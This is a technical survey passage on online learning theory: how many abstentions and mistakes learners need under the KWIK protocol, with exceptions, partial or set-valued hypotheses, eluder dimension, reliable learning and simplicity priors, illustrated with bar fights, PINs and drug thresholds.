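The learner needs no labels after its predictions, so the guarantee holds under the KWIK protocol. For the bar with ten patrons, allowing three exceptions raises the limit from 89 abstentions to 359. The learner may also give three wrong answers without receiving any feedback that they were wrong.

Every error counts against the allowance, so a recurring exception soon uses it up. In the bar example, A fights only when C is present and B is absent. The hypothesis that A starts fights and B prevents them is wrong only when A comes alone. With m = 1, the learner keeps this hypothesis after A's first night alone but deletes it after the second.

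Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, count exceptional inputs instead. They assume that the true rule differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs, however often those inputs recur. The learner sees the label after every round, whether or not it abstained, so it can remember each exception after seeing it once. Zhang and Chaudhuri ask how often the learner has to abstain to make at most k mistakes.

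If k is smaller than l, the learner may have to abstain forever, even if the class has only one hypothesis. Suppose that hypothesis is "every plan is safe", and the adversary keeps presenting new plans. If the learner answers "safe", the adversary labels the plan unsafe and uses up one exception. If the learner answers "unsafe" or abstains, the adversary labels the plan safe. After k mistakes the learner can't risk another, and the adversary still has at least one exception left, so the learner must abstain on every new plan from then on. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for learners that randomize their answers. The case k = 0 and l = 1 is the problem of the single exception, which neither audits nor labels in every round can solve.

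If k is at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner makes at most

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l))

mistakes and abstentions in total, where e ≈ 2.718. For 1,000 hypotheses and up to three exceptional inputs, the limits are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Limit on mistakes plus abstentions |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | no finite limit in general |
| 3 | 10,873 |
| 4 | 430 |
| 5 | 163 |
| 6 | 107 |

The limit for k = 3 is not tight. The simpler learner that deletes a hypothesis at its fourth error makes at most 3,999 mistakes and abstentions if it also stores the label of every input it has seen. Still, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula shows how much one additional mistake helps.

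Infinite classes need a larger mistake allowance. A class's Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that always predicts, when the truth is in the class. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that for some classes, a learner with a finite limit on abstentions must accept at least l + L mistakes. When the number of permitted mistakes, k, is at least l + L, their limit on mistakes plus abstentions is (k + 1)e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − L)). For l = 3 and L = 5, this limit is about 590 million when k = 8 and about 660 when k = 17.

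*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) studies learners that must answer every time, when some rule in the class differs from the truth on at most η inputs. It shows that a known lower bound on the number of mistakes is tight up to a constant factor. So for learners that cannot abstain, the effect of a limited number of exceptions on the number of mistakes is fairly well understood.

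All these guarantees require that the exceptions eventually stop. Suppose instead that the best of 100 hypotheses is wrong in 1% of rounds, however long the run. After T rounds, m is T/100, so the limit of (m + 1)|H| − 1 abstentions is larger than T, and a learner that abstains in every round would satisfy it. A tighter analysis can't restore the KWIK guarantee. Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bound shows that a learner with a fixed limit on abstentions has to allow at least as many mistakes as there are exceptional inputs, so if new exceptions keep arriving, the number of mistakes may keep growing too. The learner can still aim for an error rate close to that of the best hypothesis, but this would guarantee only its average accuracy.

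### Hypotheses that cover only some inputs

A hypothesis may be reliable because it makes predictions for only some inputs. Learning theorists call such a hypothesis a specialist. For example, "If A comes to the bar alone, there will be a fight" makes no prediction for nights when A stays at home or comes with other people. It is more plausible that a class contains one correct specialist than a complete account of what happens at the bar.

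Suppose some specialist g in H is never wrong when it makes a prediction, and the learner sees the label after every round. The learner can then consider only the specialists that make a prediction for the current input. If they all agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, or if no specialist makes a prediction, it abstains. After seeing the label, it deletes every specialist whose prediction was wrong.

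Whenever the learner makes a mistake, every specialist that made the prediction was wrong, so the learner deletes at least one. The same happens after every disagreement. Since g is never wrong, it stays, and the mistakes and disagreements together number at most |H| − 1. The learner's only other abstentions come on inputs for which no remaining specialist makes a prediction, and g is one of those remaining. ∎

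So the learner soon does as well as g wherever g applies, but it may abstain indefinitely elsewhere. Under the KWIK protocol, which hides the label whenever the learner predicts, even this guarantee fails. Suppose g applies only when A is present, and a worthless specialist predicts peace whenever B is present without A. On those nights only the worthless specialist makes a prediction, so the learner repeats it, sees no label, and may be wrong every time.

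The learner can avoid such mistakes by predicting only when every remaining specialist makes the same prediction. One of them is g, so every prediction the learner makes is correct. But this rule doesn't limit how often the learner abstains. If the class contains a specialist that never predicts, no label can refute it, so the learner abstains in every round.

### Hypotheses that allow several outcomes

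*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that give a set of possible labels for each input. Suppose a learner has to predict a car's motion without assuming anything about the driver. A car at rest may stay still or start to move, but physics and the car's design limit how far it can get in the next second. A hypothesis can describe these limits without a model of the driver. Another example is the grammar of a programming language. In a Python file that begins with "2=", the next symbol must be another "=". After "2==", many symbols are possible, but "#" isn't one of them. A specialist that makes no prediction is the special case in which the hypothesis allows every label.

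The learner also predicts a set of labels, α. The true hypothesis h* is one that always allows the label that occurs, and a prediction for input x succeeds if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The predicted set must contain the label y and nothing that h* rules out. Kosoy calls violating the first condition an overconfidence mistake and violating the second an underconfidence mistake. The second condition prevents a learner from succeeding by always predicting that anything might happen. Because the learner observes y but not h*, it always detects an overconfidence mistake but may never detect an underconfidence mistake.

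Kosoy proves that a finite class requires at most |H| − 1 mistakes of both kinds together. A simple learner shows why. For each input, it predicts only the labels that all remaining hypotheses allow. This set can never contain a label that h* forbids, so the learner is never underconfident. If the actual label falls outside the set, at least one hypothesis had ruled it out, and the learner deletes that hypothesis. It never deletes h*, so this happens at most |H| − 1 times. ∎

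This learner is bolder than a KWIK learner, because it rules out a label as soon as one remaining hypothesis does. A cautious learner would instead include every label that any remaining hypothesis allows. Nothing would ever happen outside its predicted set, which is what a safety engineer would want, but it could remain underconfident forever. If one hypothesis in H allows everything, no observation can refute it, and the cautious learner always predicts that anything might happen. A learner for that class can't both avoid every overconfidence mistake and limit the number of underconfidence mistakes.

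Incomplete hypotheses can also make learning much slower. In ordinary online learning, if the true rule is in a class of 1,000 hypotheses, a learner that always answers can keep its mistakes to at most 9. Kosoy gives a class of incomplete hypotheses for which the adversary can force |H| − 1 mistakes, or 999 for a class of the same size.

For infinite classes, Kosoy proves that the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, in which case it learns nothing useful. One of Kosoy's examples of √N growth can be pictured as a learner walking down an endless corridor and predicting whether the doors it passes are locked. Under each hypothesis, one particular door is always locked and the others may be locked or unlocked at any time.

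When a door has been locked every time so far, predicting "locked or unlocked" is underconfident if it is the special door, and predicting "locked" is overconfident if the door turns out to be unlocked. Suppose the learner predicts "locked" only for doors it has seen locked at least √N times and never unlocked. It can then be underconfident about the special door at most √N times. It can be overconfident at most once for each door it has seen √N times, and there are at most √N such doors in N rounds. It therefore makes at most 2√N mistakes, or 2,000 in a million rounds.

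No deterministic learner can do much better. The adversary presents √N doors in turn, each up to √N times, and keeps a door locked as long as the learner's prediction allows both states. Once the learner commits to "locked", the adversary unlocks the door and moves on. If the learner commits on every door, it makes √N overconfidence mistakes, and the special door can be one the adversary hasn't presented. If the learner never commits on one of the doors, that door can be the special one, and the learner has been underconfident √N times.

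Kosoy also connects this setting to apple tasting, in which a learner must classify each input as 0 or 1 and sees the label only if it answers 1, just as a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. For every class of ordinary hypotheses in apple tasting, there is a class of incomplete hypotheses for which the best deterministic learner makes the same number of mistakes in the worst case, even though it sees the label in every round. Hidden labels, which KWIK learners also face, can therefore cause as many mistakes as hypotheses that allow too many labels.

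Kosoy still assumes that a true hypothesis is in the class H. This assumption is easier to satisfy than usual, because a designer can weaken a hypothesis until it is safe to believe. But a single event that a hypothesis rules out is enough to refute it. Kosoy gives the example of a messaging app that learns which emojis fit a conversation, and concedes that a user may occasionally choose one that makes no sense, which the theory does not account for. The case where no hypothesis in H is always true remains open, and Kosoy reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods do not apply.

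### Incomplete hypotheses that guarantee a reward

Researchers studying incomplete hypotheses for agents call a class of hypotheses quasi-realizable if none of them describes the environment fully but at least one makes only true claims about it. They illustrate the idea with an agent that repeatedly picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward that depends on its choice. If the reward is a cubic polynomial of the number, four trials determine it. If the reward could be any function, the agent learns nothing about the numbers it hasn't tried, and no strategy is sure to find the best one.

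In a useful middle case, each hypothesis is a lower bound on the reward, such as "the reward is at least this cubic", and doesn't specify how much higher the reward might be. The agent can hope to earn at least as much as the best correct lower bound guarantees, but it can't hope to find the best number.

With a finite class, a simple strategy achieves this in all but |H| − 1 rounds. The agent finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward anywhere, and picks the number where it promises this. If the reward is as high as promised, it is at least as high as any correct hypothesis could guarantee, because every correct hypothesis is still on the list. If the reward is lower, the agent deletes the hypothesis that made the promise. Since it never deletes a correct hypothesis, it is disappointed at most |H| − 1 times. ∎

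The proof assumes nothing about the reward except the lower bound, so the reward may change from round to round. The infra-Bayesianism research programme extends this approach to uncertain outcomes, using hypotheses that give sets of probability distributions. Kosoy explains that in this work the agent's reward is compared with the maximin reward of the true hypothesis. This is the most an agent could secure if the environment always chose the worst outcome the hypothesis allows.

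The guarantee can be no better than the best true hypothesis. If the only true claim in the class is that the reward is at least zero, the agent may end up with zero. The agent discovers that a claim is false only by acting on it, so this strategy has the same danger as optimism about unknown edges.

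## How abstentions grow with the size of the hypothesis class

A designer can enlarge H until it very likely contains the exact true rule. But each added hypothesis can disagree with the others, and a KWIK learner has to abstain wherever the remaining hypotheses disagree. For some classes, doubling |H| adds one to the limit on abstentions, and for others it doubles the limit.

### Classes of similar size, very different limits

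Suppose a KWIK learner has to predict whether a four-digit PIN will open a phone, and H contains one hypothesis for each of the 10,000 PINs. Any PIN it hasn't seen might be the right one, so in the worst case it abstains 9,999 times. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the PIN. Sayedi and colleagues make the same point with strings of n bits. If exactly one string is positive, a KWIK learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, while a mistake-bound learner needs one mistake.

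They also show that the enumeration limit of |H| − 1 is tight if, for every set of two or more hypotheses from H, there is an input on which exactly one member disagrees with all the others. The adversary presents that input, and the learner has to abstain because either label is possible. The adversary then gives the label that eliminates only the hypothesis that disagrees, and repeats this until one hypothesis is left.

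Thresholds satisfy the condition. Suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown dose. If a doctor raises the dose one milligram at a time, the learner abstains at every step, and each "safe" label rules out only one threshold. A careful doctor would raise the dose this way, so the worst case can occur without an adversary.

Conjunctions, rules that require several conditions to hold at once, can also force many abstentions. Suppose a mentor approves a plan only if it passes certain checks from a list of n, and the learner doesn't know which checks matter. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions, while a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes. The exponential growth appears, for example, when the checks are arranged in pairs, the mentor requires one check from each pair, and the environment presents only plans that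 pass exactly one check from each pair. Such a plan is approved only if it passes all the required checks, so each rejection rules out just one of the 2^(n/2) possible requirements, as with PINs.

Some very large classes require few abstentions. Suppose an unknown subset of 40 switches controls a lamp, and flipping any switch in the subset changes whether the lamp is on. There are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, about a trillion, but a result proved in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) implies that the learner needs to abstain at most 40 times. The reasoning is similar to that in the navigation example. Each setting of the switches is a vector of 40 zeros and ones. If a new vector is a sum of earlier ones (with 1 + 1 = 0), the learner can compute the lamp's state. Otherwise it abstains, which can happen at most once for each of the 40 dimensions.

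For any class H of yes-or-no rules, a learner that never errs needs at least log₂|H| abstentions in the worst case, so no such class can do better than the lamp. The proof uses a list of inputs on which any two hypotheses differ at least once. The labels that the learner receives after abstaining determine its predictions on the rest of the list. Those predictions are all correct, so the labels it receives also determine which hypothesis is true. With at most m abstentions, it receives at most m yes-or-no labels, which can distinguish at most 2ᵐ hypotheses, so 2ᵐ must be at least |H|. An infinite class of yes-or-no rules therefore has no finite limit on worst-case abstentions.

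| Class | Hypotheses | Abstentions if no mistakes allowed | Mistakes if no abstentions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One special input among 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1,048,575 | 1 |
| Safe up to one of 2²⁰ doses | 2²⁰ | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Must pass an unknown set of 40 checks | 2⁴⁰ | at least 1,048,575 | at most 41 |
| Lamp with 40 switches | 2⁴⁰ | 40 | 40 |

Numerical labels carry more information, so the learner of linear costs needed only d abstentions even though its class was infinite. With noise, the d³/ε⁴ bound comes to ten billion abstentions for 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Balsubramani cites a much smaller bound of about d/ε², or 10,000, for environments that fix all inputs in advance. An agent whose actions affect what it sees next can't assume that its inputs are fixed in advance.

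Designers can also enlarge H by adding whole families of rules, which can add few abstentions. Li and colleagues run a separate KWIK learner for each of k families. The combined learner abstains when any of these learners abstains or when two of them disagree, and it discards every learner whose prediction was wrong. Its limit on abstentions is the sum of the separate limits plus k − 1. (Their formula has 1 − k, but their proof gives k − 1.) In their example, one family contains distances from an unknown point on a line, and the other contains straight-line functions. After the labels 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8, the two learners predict 3 and 5/3 at x = 1. The combined learner abstains once more, and the label 3 eliminates the straight lines. A designer who is unsure which of ten simple theories is right can therefore include all ten. The number of abstentions becomes very large when a family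 is rich enough to contain something like the PINs.

### Fewer abstentions in exchange for a few mistakes

The PIN learner avoids 9,999 abstentions by making one mistake. Sayedi and colleagues extend this tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions to any finite class, using the protocol that reveals the label after every round.

Suppose the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many remaining hypotheses predict each label. If the minority contains at least √|H| hypotheses, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the majority's label. After each abstention, the true label eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before making a mistake. If it makes one, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain, and it switches to ordinary enumeration, which adds fewer than √|H| abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|.

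With k mistakes allowed, the learner sets the threshold at s = |H|^(k/(k+1)) and recalculates it after each mistake, using the number of remaining hypotheses and the number of mistakes it has left. Sayedi and colleagues show that it abstains at most

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

times. The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the threshold is 1, so the learner abstains at any disagreement, and enumeration gives at most |H| − 1 abstentions. Now assume the bound holds for k − 1 mistakes. Before the first mistake, each abstention eliminates at least s hypotheses, so there are at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) of them. The first mistake leaves fewer than |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses and k − 1 permitted mistakes. By assumption, the learner then abstains at most k(|H|^(k/(k+1)))^(1/k) = k|H|^(1/(k+1)) more times. Adding the two numbers gives the bound. ∎ (The printed pseudocode abstains only when the minority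 is larger than s, which would let the learner make one mistake too many.)

The threshold rule resembles a well-known puzzle in which you use two identical eggs to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you would have to try every floor from the bottom up, just as a learner that may not err eliminates thresholds one at a time. A second egg lets you skip floors, because if the first breaks you can search the skipped floors one by one. In a 100-storey building, trying every tenth floor takes up to 19 drops, while starting at floor 14, then going up 13 floors, then 12, and so on takes at most 14. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and k mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs, because the last egg can break only when the search is over. The learner with one permitted mistake can reduce its limit from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|) by shrinking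 its threshold in a similar way.

Zhang and Chaudhuri found the optimal strategy for a deterministic learner that may make at most k mistakes. The largest total number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on this learner is the extended Littlestone dimension, written ELdim(H, k). For each disputed input, the learner works out the worst that could follow if it answered yes, answered no or abstained, and chooses the option with the smallest worst case.

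For example, suppose four thresholds remain, the learner may make one more mistake, and three of the thresholds imply that a dose is safe. If the learner answers "safe" and is wrong, only one threshold remains and there is nothing left to learn. If it is right, three thresholds remain and it may still make one mistake, which is enough to finish without abstaining. Answering therefore leads to at most one mistake or abstention in total, while abstaining could lead to two.

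For finite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that ELdim(H, k) is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. For thresholds this limit is exact. The table compares the two limits for a million hypotheses.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Sayedi and colleagues' limit on abstentions | Zhang and Chaudhuri's limit on mistakes plus abstentions |
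|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 10 | 38 | 20 |
| 19 or more | 0 (by majority vote) | 19 |

A learner that always follows the majority of the hypotheses left on the list never abstains, and it makes at most 19 mistakes because each one eliminates at least half the list. Most of the reduction in abstentions comes from allowing the first few mistakes.

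With an infinite hypothesis class, permitting more mistakes may not gradually reduce abstentions. If every plan is safe except at most l of them, a learner permitted l mistakes never needs to abstain, but with fewer permitted mistakes there is no finite limit on its abstentions. If a drug's safe limit could be any real number, no finite number of permitted mistakes gives a finite limit on abstentions.

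Whether this trade is acceptable depends on which mistakes the learner makes. The PIN learner always errs on the special input, which is the one that matters. If that input were the only dangerous plan among a million, the learner would classify it as safe.

Disjunctions, rules under which any one of several features is enough, are easier to learn with few abstentions. Suppose a plan is dangerous if it has at least one feature from an unknown list of red flags, and there are n possible features. Sayedi and colleagues give a simple learner for this class. It answers "dangerous" if the plan has a known red flag, and "safe" if it knows all the plan's features are harmless. If the plan has exactly one unknown feature and no known red flag, it abstains and learns whether that feature is a red flag. If there are two or more unknown features, it answers "dangerous". When this is wrong, all the unknown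 features must be harmless, so each mistake settles at least two. With M mistakes, the learner abstains at most n − 2M times, and it never calls a dangerous plan safe.

For this class in general, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) prove in *Learning Disjunctions* that a learner whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n must abstain more times than any polynomial in n. They also give an efficient learner that limits mistakes to any fixed fraction of n, such as 1%, and abstains a number of times proportional to n, although the constant grows exponentially as the fraction shrinks.

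### What the bound gives for a large neural network

A neural network that answers yes or no and has 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each is specified by 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the class of all such networks has at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) members. With 1,000 permitted mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues' bound is still about 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) abstentions. Even with 1.6 trillion permitted mistakes, it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

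These numbers don't predict how often a learner would abstain. A learner that has no hypotheses and memorizes every label abstains at most once per distinct input. If inputs are texts of a million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2^(1.7 × 10⁷) possible inputs. That number is enormous, but it is far below the bound for the learner with hypotheses and 1,000 permitted mistakes.

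Part of the excess comes from counting parameter settings instead of rules. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's answers unchanged, so a layer of 10,000 units has about 2^118,000 equivalent arrangements. Across 100 such layers, this accounts for only about 12 million of the 16 trillion bits. Many other settings also give the same answers, for instance because they differ too little to change any answer from yes to no, but we can't work out how many from the parameter count.

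The bound also assumes the least informative sequence of inputs. In the lamp example, every abstention halves the list of hypotheses, and ordinary inputs may likewise eliminate many networks at once. The lower bound of log₂|H| is more informative here. If the networks could express 2^(10¹²) different rules, a learner that never errs would need at least a trillion abstentions on some sequence of inputs, however it chose when to abstain. A KWIK guarantee has to cover that sequence even if a real deployment never produces it.

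### Numerical predictions and the eluder dimension

Counting hypotheses gives no useful bound for rules with continuous parameters, because there are infinitely many such rules. Li and colleagues left open whether some notion of dimension could give KWIK bounds instead. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to study exploration, comes close to being such a notion. It measures how long an environment can keep presenting inputs that might still surprise the learner.

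Li, Foster and colleagues use the following version. For a class F, a true function f* and an error tolerance ε, it is essentially the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₘ and functions f₁, …, fₘ in F such that, for every i,

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε².

The second condition requires fᵢ to fit the truth closely on all earlier inputs, and the first requires it to be off by more than ε on the new one. (The full definition takes the largest such m over all tolerances of at least ε and all choices of f* in F.)

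For yes-or-no rules without noise, fᵢ must agree exactly with f* on the earlier inputs and disagree on xᵢ. A learner that never errs must abstain on xᵢ, because the labels so far fit both functions. Enumeration abstains only on such inputs, so the eluder dimension equals the best possible abstention bound in this case.

Li, Foster and colleagues also show what makes this bound large. A class of yes-or-no rules has a finite eluder dimension only if its lists of PIN-like rules and its lists of thresholds are both limited in length. The dimension is then at most 4 to the power of the longest list's length. Linear classifiers, which draw a straight boundary between yes and no, contain arbitrarily long lists of both kinds, so their eluder dimension is infinite.

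Linear functions with numerical outputs behave much better. If inputs have length at most 1 and weight vectors have length at most R, the eluder dimension is d log(R/ε) up to a constant factor. For generalized linear models, which pass the output of a linear function through a fixed curve, the best upper bound in the same paper has an extra factor of (L/μ)², where L and μ are the steepest and shallowest slopes of the curve. For the logistic curve between −5 and 5, this factor is about 1,400. Li, Foster and colleagues left open whether the factor is necessary, and *Eluder dimension* (2026) later proved a lower bound on the eluder dimension of these models.

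The bound is uninformative if the curve has a flat part, because μ is then zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, outputs max(z, 0), where z is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. Its output is flat for all negative z. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single such unit is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R now limits the weights and the constant together. With 100 inputs and a tolerance of 2.5% of R, this lower bound is 10⁵⁰ for a rule with 101 parameters.

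The designer of a hard case can choose the constant so that the unit outputs zero on nearly the whole sphere of possible inputs and rises only near one point, forming a small hill. The number comes from how many of these hills fit on the sphere without overlapping, which is enormous in high dimensions. The learner can't tell whether there is a hill at a given point without seeing a label from nearby, so the hills are a continuous version of the PINs.

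Dong, Yang and Ma independently proved a similar lower bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proposes another dimension, which is never larger than the eluder dimension. This dimension also grows exponentially for ReLU functions, so the exponential growth is not specific to one definition.

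Dong and colleagues also show that enlarging the class can greatly increase the number of trials an agent needs, even when the truth is simple. In their example, an agent repeatedly picks a point on a sphere and receives a reward that is a linear function of the point. If its class contains only linear functions, it can solve for the weights after d observations. If the class instead contains two-layer networks with d hidden units, and the agent always tries the point with the highest reward that any remaining network allows, it needs exponentially many trials. It keeps trying points that might have a high reward, finds that they don't, and rules out only a tiny part of the class each time.

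Their own algorithm therefore looks for a point that no small step can improve, rather than the best point overall. It needs far fewer trials because the agent only has to predict rewards well near its current position.

### Reliable learning when the inputs come from a fixed distribution

Many of these abstentions occur because an adversary chooses the inputs. In the late 1980s, Rivest and Sloan studied a milder problem, which they called reliable and probably useful learning. It is PAC learning, except that the learner must never be wrong and may abstain on a small fraction ε of new inputs. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020), researchers had mostly dropped this model by the early 1990s. Kivinen had shown that even simple classes, such as rectangles, can require exponentially many examples under a uniform distribution.

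El-Yaniv and Wiener later revived the idea as perfect selective classification. Their learner is a batch version of enumeration, which sees no more labels after the initial examples. Balsubramani reports their result that after m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a fraction

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

of new inputs. With 1,000 hypotheses, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, this is about 0.7%. An ordinary PAC learner needs only about 1,400 examples to reach an error rate of 0.7% with the same confidence, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of |H|.

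No other learner that is guaranteed to make no errors can abstain less. When two hypotheses that fit all the examples disagree on an input, either could be the true rule, so any label the learner predicts could be wrong.

Even with a fixed distribution, an infinite class can force the learner to abstain almost everywhere. Balsubramani describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, in which the inputs lie on two arcs and a straight line separates the positive arc from the negative one. If the arcs are shallow and bulge towards each other, then for any new point, some line fits all the examples seen so far but separates the point from those on its own arc. The learner therefore abstains, however many examples it has seen. A learner that drew any line between the positive and negative examples would soon be right nearly all the time.

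Another version handles classes that contain no perfect rule. It keeps every hypothesis whose error on the examples is within a set margin of the lowest, and again predicts only where they agree. With high probability, and under a condition on how errors vary across the class, its error on the inputs where it predicts is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in H. The margin has to be wide. With 100,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10 (the class can label some set of 10 inputs in every possible way, but no larger set), it is about 19 percentage points. Many poor hypotheses fall within that margin, and any one of them can cause an abstention.

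Hopkins and colleagues found that a learner needs far fewer questions to learn reliably if it can ask for comparisons as well as labels. A comparison tells it which of two inputs scores higher on the linear function behind the labels, as when a mentor says which of two plans is safer. If x′ scores higher than x, then moving any other input in the direction from x to x′ also raises its score. The learner can therefore start from a known positive input and infer that inputs farther in that direction are positive too. With labels alone, a learner whose examples are all positive can be sure only of inputs that lie between them, and in high dimensions most of the space lies outside that region.

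For inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the number of randomly chosen examples the learner needs grows like (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) with labels alone and like d/ε with comparisons. In 10 dimensions with ε = 1%, these expressions equal 100 billion and 1,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and some factors that depend on the dimension. If the learner can choose which inputs to ask about, the first number falls only to about a billion, and the second falls to a few hundred.

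Similar results hold for other distributions that don't put too much probability far from the centre or in thin slices. These results still require a truly linear score and a mentor whose comparisons are always correct. Their guarantee that abstentions are rare covers only inputs from the same distribution.

### Does a preference for simple rules avoid the count?

The size of a huge class might hardly matter if the learner gave simple rules more weight instead of treating all rules equally. For example, a rule that takes b bits to describe could get weight 2^(−b), with total weight at most 1.

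If the learner always sides with the greater weight, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most b mistakes, whether H contains a million rules or 2^(1.6 × 10¹³).

The proof for k permitted mistakes also carries over. Replace the number of hypotheses with their total weight, measured in units of 2^(−b), and the limit on abstentions becomes

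(k + 1)2^(b/(k+1)).

Suppose the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as many as a short sentence of plain text. With 99 permitted mistakes, the learner abstains at most 102,400 times, far below the figure for the large network. With no permitted mistakes, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Preferring simple rules makes the limit depend on the complexity of the true rule instead of the size of the class, but if no mistakes are permitted, the limit still grows exponentially with that complexity.

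The learner also needs b in advance, because b determines when it may ignore hypotheses that disagree with its prediction. If the true rule is more complex than the designer assumed, the learner may ignore that rule and predict wrongly. The choice of b is therefore also a realizability assumption.

Exceptions make b hard to choose. Reversing a simple rule's answer on one input that needs 200 bits to specify produces a new rule that takes roughly 200 bits more than the old one. If b is too small to include the new rule, the learner will confidently apply the simple rule to the exception. If b is large enough, the class also includes about 2²⁰⁰ equally complex rules with one exception each, and the PIN problem returns. Likewise, a strong preference for linear functions would have kept Dong and colleagues' agent from searching endlessly for hills, but also from finding a real one.

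The prior helps most if the true rule really is a random draw from it, and if the environment chooses inputs without knowing the rule. Suppose the learner abstains whenever it gives its less likely answer a probability of at least p. Each label it then receives provides, on average, at least

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the rule. The labels can't provide more information in total than the entropy of the prior, which measures the initial uncertainty in bits. The expected number of abstentions is therefore at most the entropy divided by h(p). With an entropy of 1,000 bits and p = 1%, this is about 12,400.

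This limit is manageable, but it applies to a learner that accepts up to a 1% chance of error on each prediction. The learner sees no label after it predicts, so it may repeat the same error indefinitely.

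## When almost every situation is new

A robot in a busy building almost never meets the same situation twice, because the people, light and objects keep changing. If a KWIK learner had to abstain in every new situation, it would never stop abstaining. Whether it can avoid this depends on what is new about each situation and on what its hypothesis class assumes about the things that vary.

### Four kinds of novelty

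In the original run at the bar, the first night with both A and C was a new combination of familiar features. The learner didn't need to abstain, because the remaining hypotheses all predicted the same outcome for that night.

A new feature may also be irrelevant. Suppose the bar starts to play music on some nights, and the music doesn't affect the fights. If H refers only to who is present, the learner ignores the music and keeps predicting. But if H allows the instigator and the peacemaker to be different people on nights with music, the labels from quiet nights don't help, and the learner may need another five abstentions. Li and colleagues show that the limits on abstentions add up when separate groups of inputs may follow separate rules. Ten yes-or-no features that might matter in this way create 1,024 groups, which raises the limit from 5 to 5,120 even if none of the features matters.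 Leaving the features out of H keeps the limit at 5, but then the learner will be confidently wrong if one of them does matter.

Sometimes the outcome is not in the label set. If the bar catches fire on a night when the learner has abstained, the label "fire" contradicts every remaining hypothesis, and the learner discovers that H is wrong. (The earlier proof that the list never empties assumed only two possible labels.) If the learner has made a prediction that night, it doesn't find this out because it sees no label.

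The rule may also change while the situations look the same. The original run ended with B as the instigator and C as the peacemaker. If A later takes over as peacemaker, the learner will wrongly predict a fight when A and B come and peace when B and C come. The new rule is in H, but the learner deleted it on the first night.

A designer can add hypotheses that allow for such a change, one for each night on which it might happen. The learner then has to abstain whenever the old and new rules disagree about the group present, because the change might have happened since it last checked. A label that fits the old rule shows only that the change hasn't happened yet, so if it never happens, the learner keeps asking for labels indefinitely.

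### When nothing is assumed about the rule

Suppose H contains every possible function from inputs to "yes" or "no". Take any set of labelled inputs and a new input x. One function in H fits all the labels and gives "yes" for x, and another fits them equally well and gives "no". Either could be the true rule, so a learner that must not err has to abstain on every new input. ∎

Allowing the learner to fail with probability δ hardly helps. If a fair coin flip determines each input's label, the learner's first answer on a new input is wrong with probability 1/2, whatever it has seen before. To keep the probability of a failed run below δ, it must keep the probability of ever answering on a new input below 2δ. The best it can do is memorize labels and repeat them when an input recurs.

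If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the memorizing learner abstains with a probability equal to the missing mass, the probability that the next input is one it has never seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of inputs seen exactly once. To see why, pick one of the n observations at random and compare it with the others. It is new relative to them exactly when its input occurs only once in the data, which has probability N₁/n. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after n − 1 observations, which is at most 1/n larger than the missing mass after n.

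For example, suppose a help desk has logged 20 requests: nine about passwords, five about printers, three about email, and three about problems that came up once each. The estimate is 3/20, so a learner that memorizes answers should expect to abstain on about 15% of new requests. With so few observations, this is only a rough guide. (The same count of things seen once appears in a theory of why language models invent facts.)

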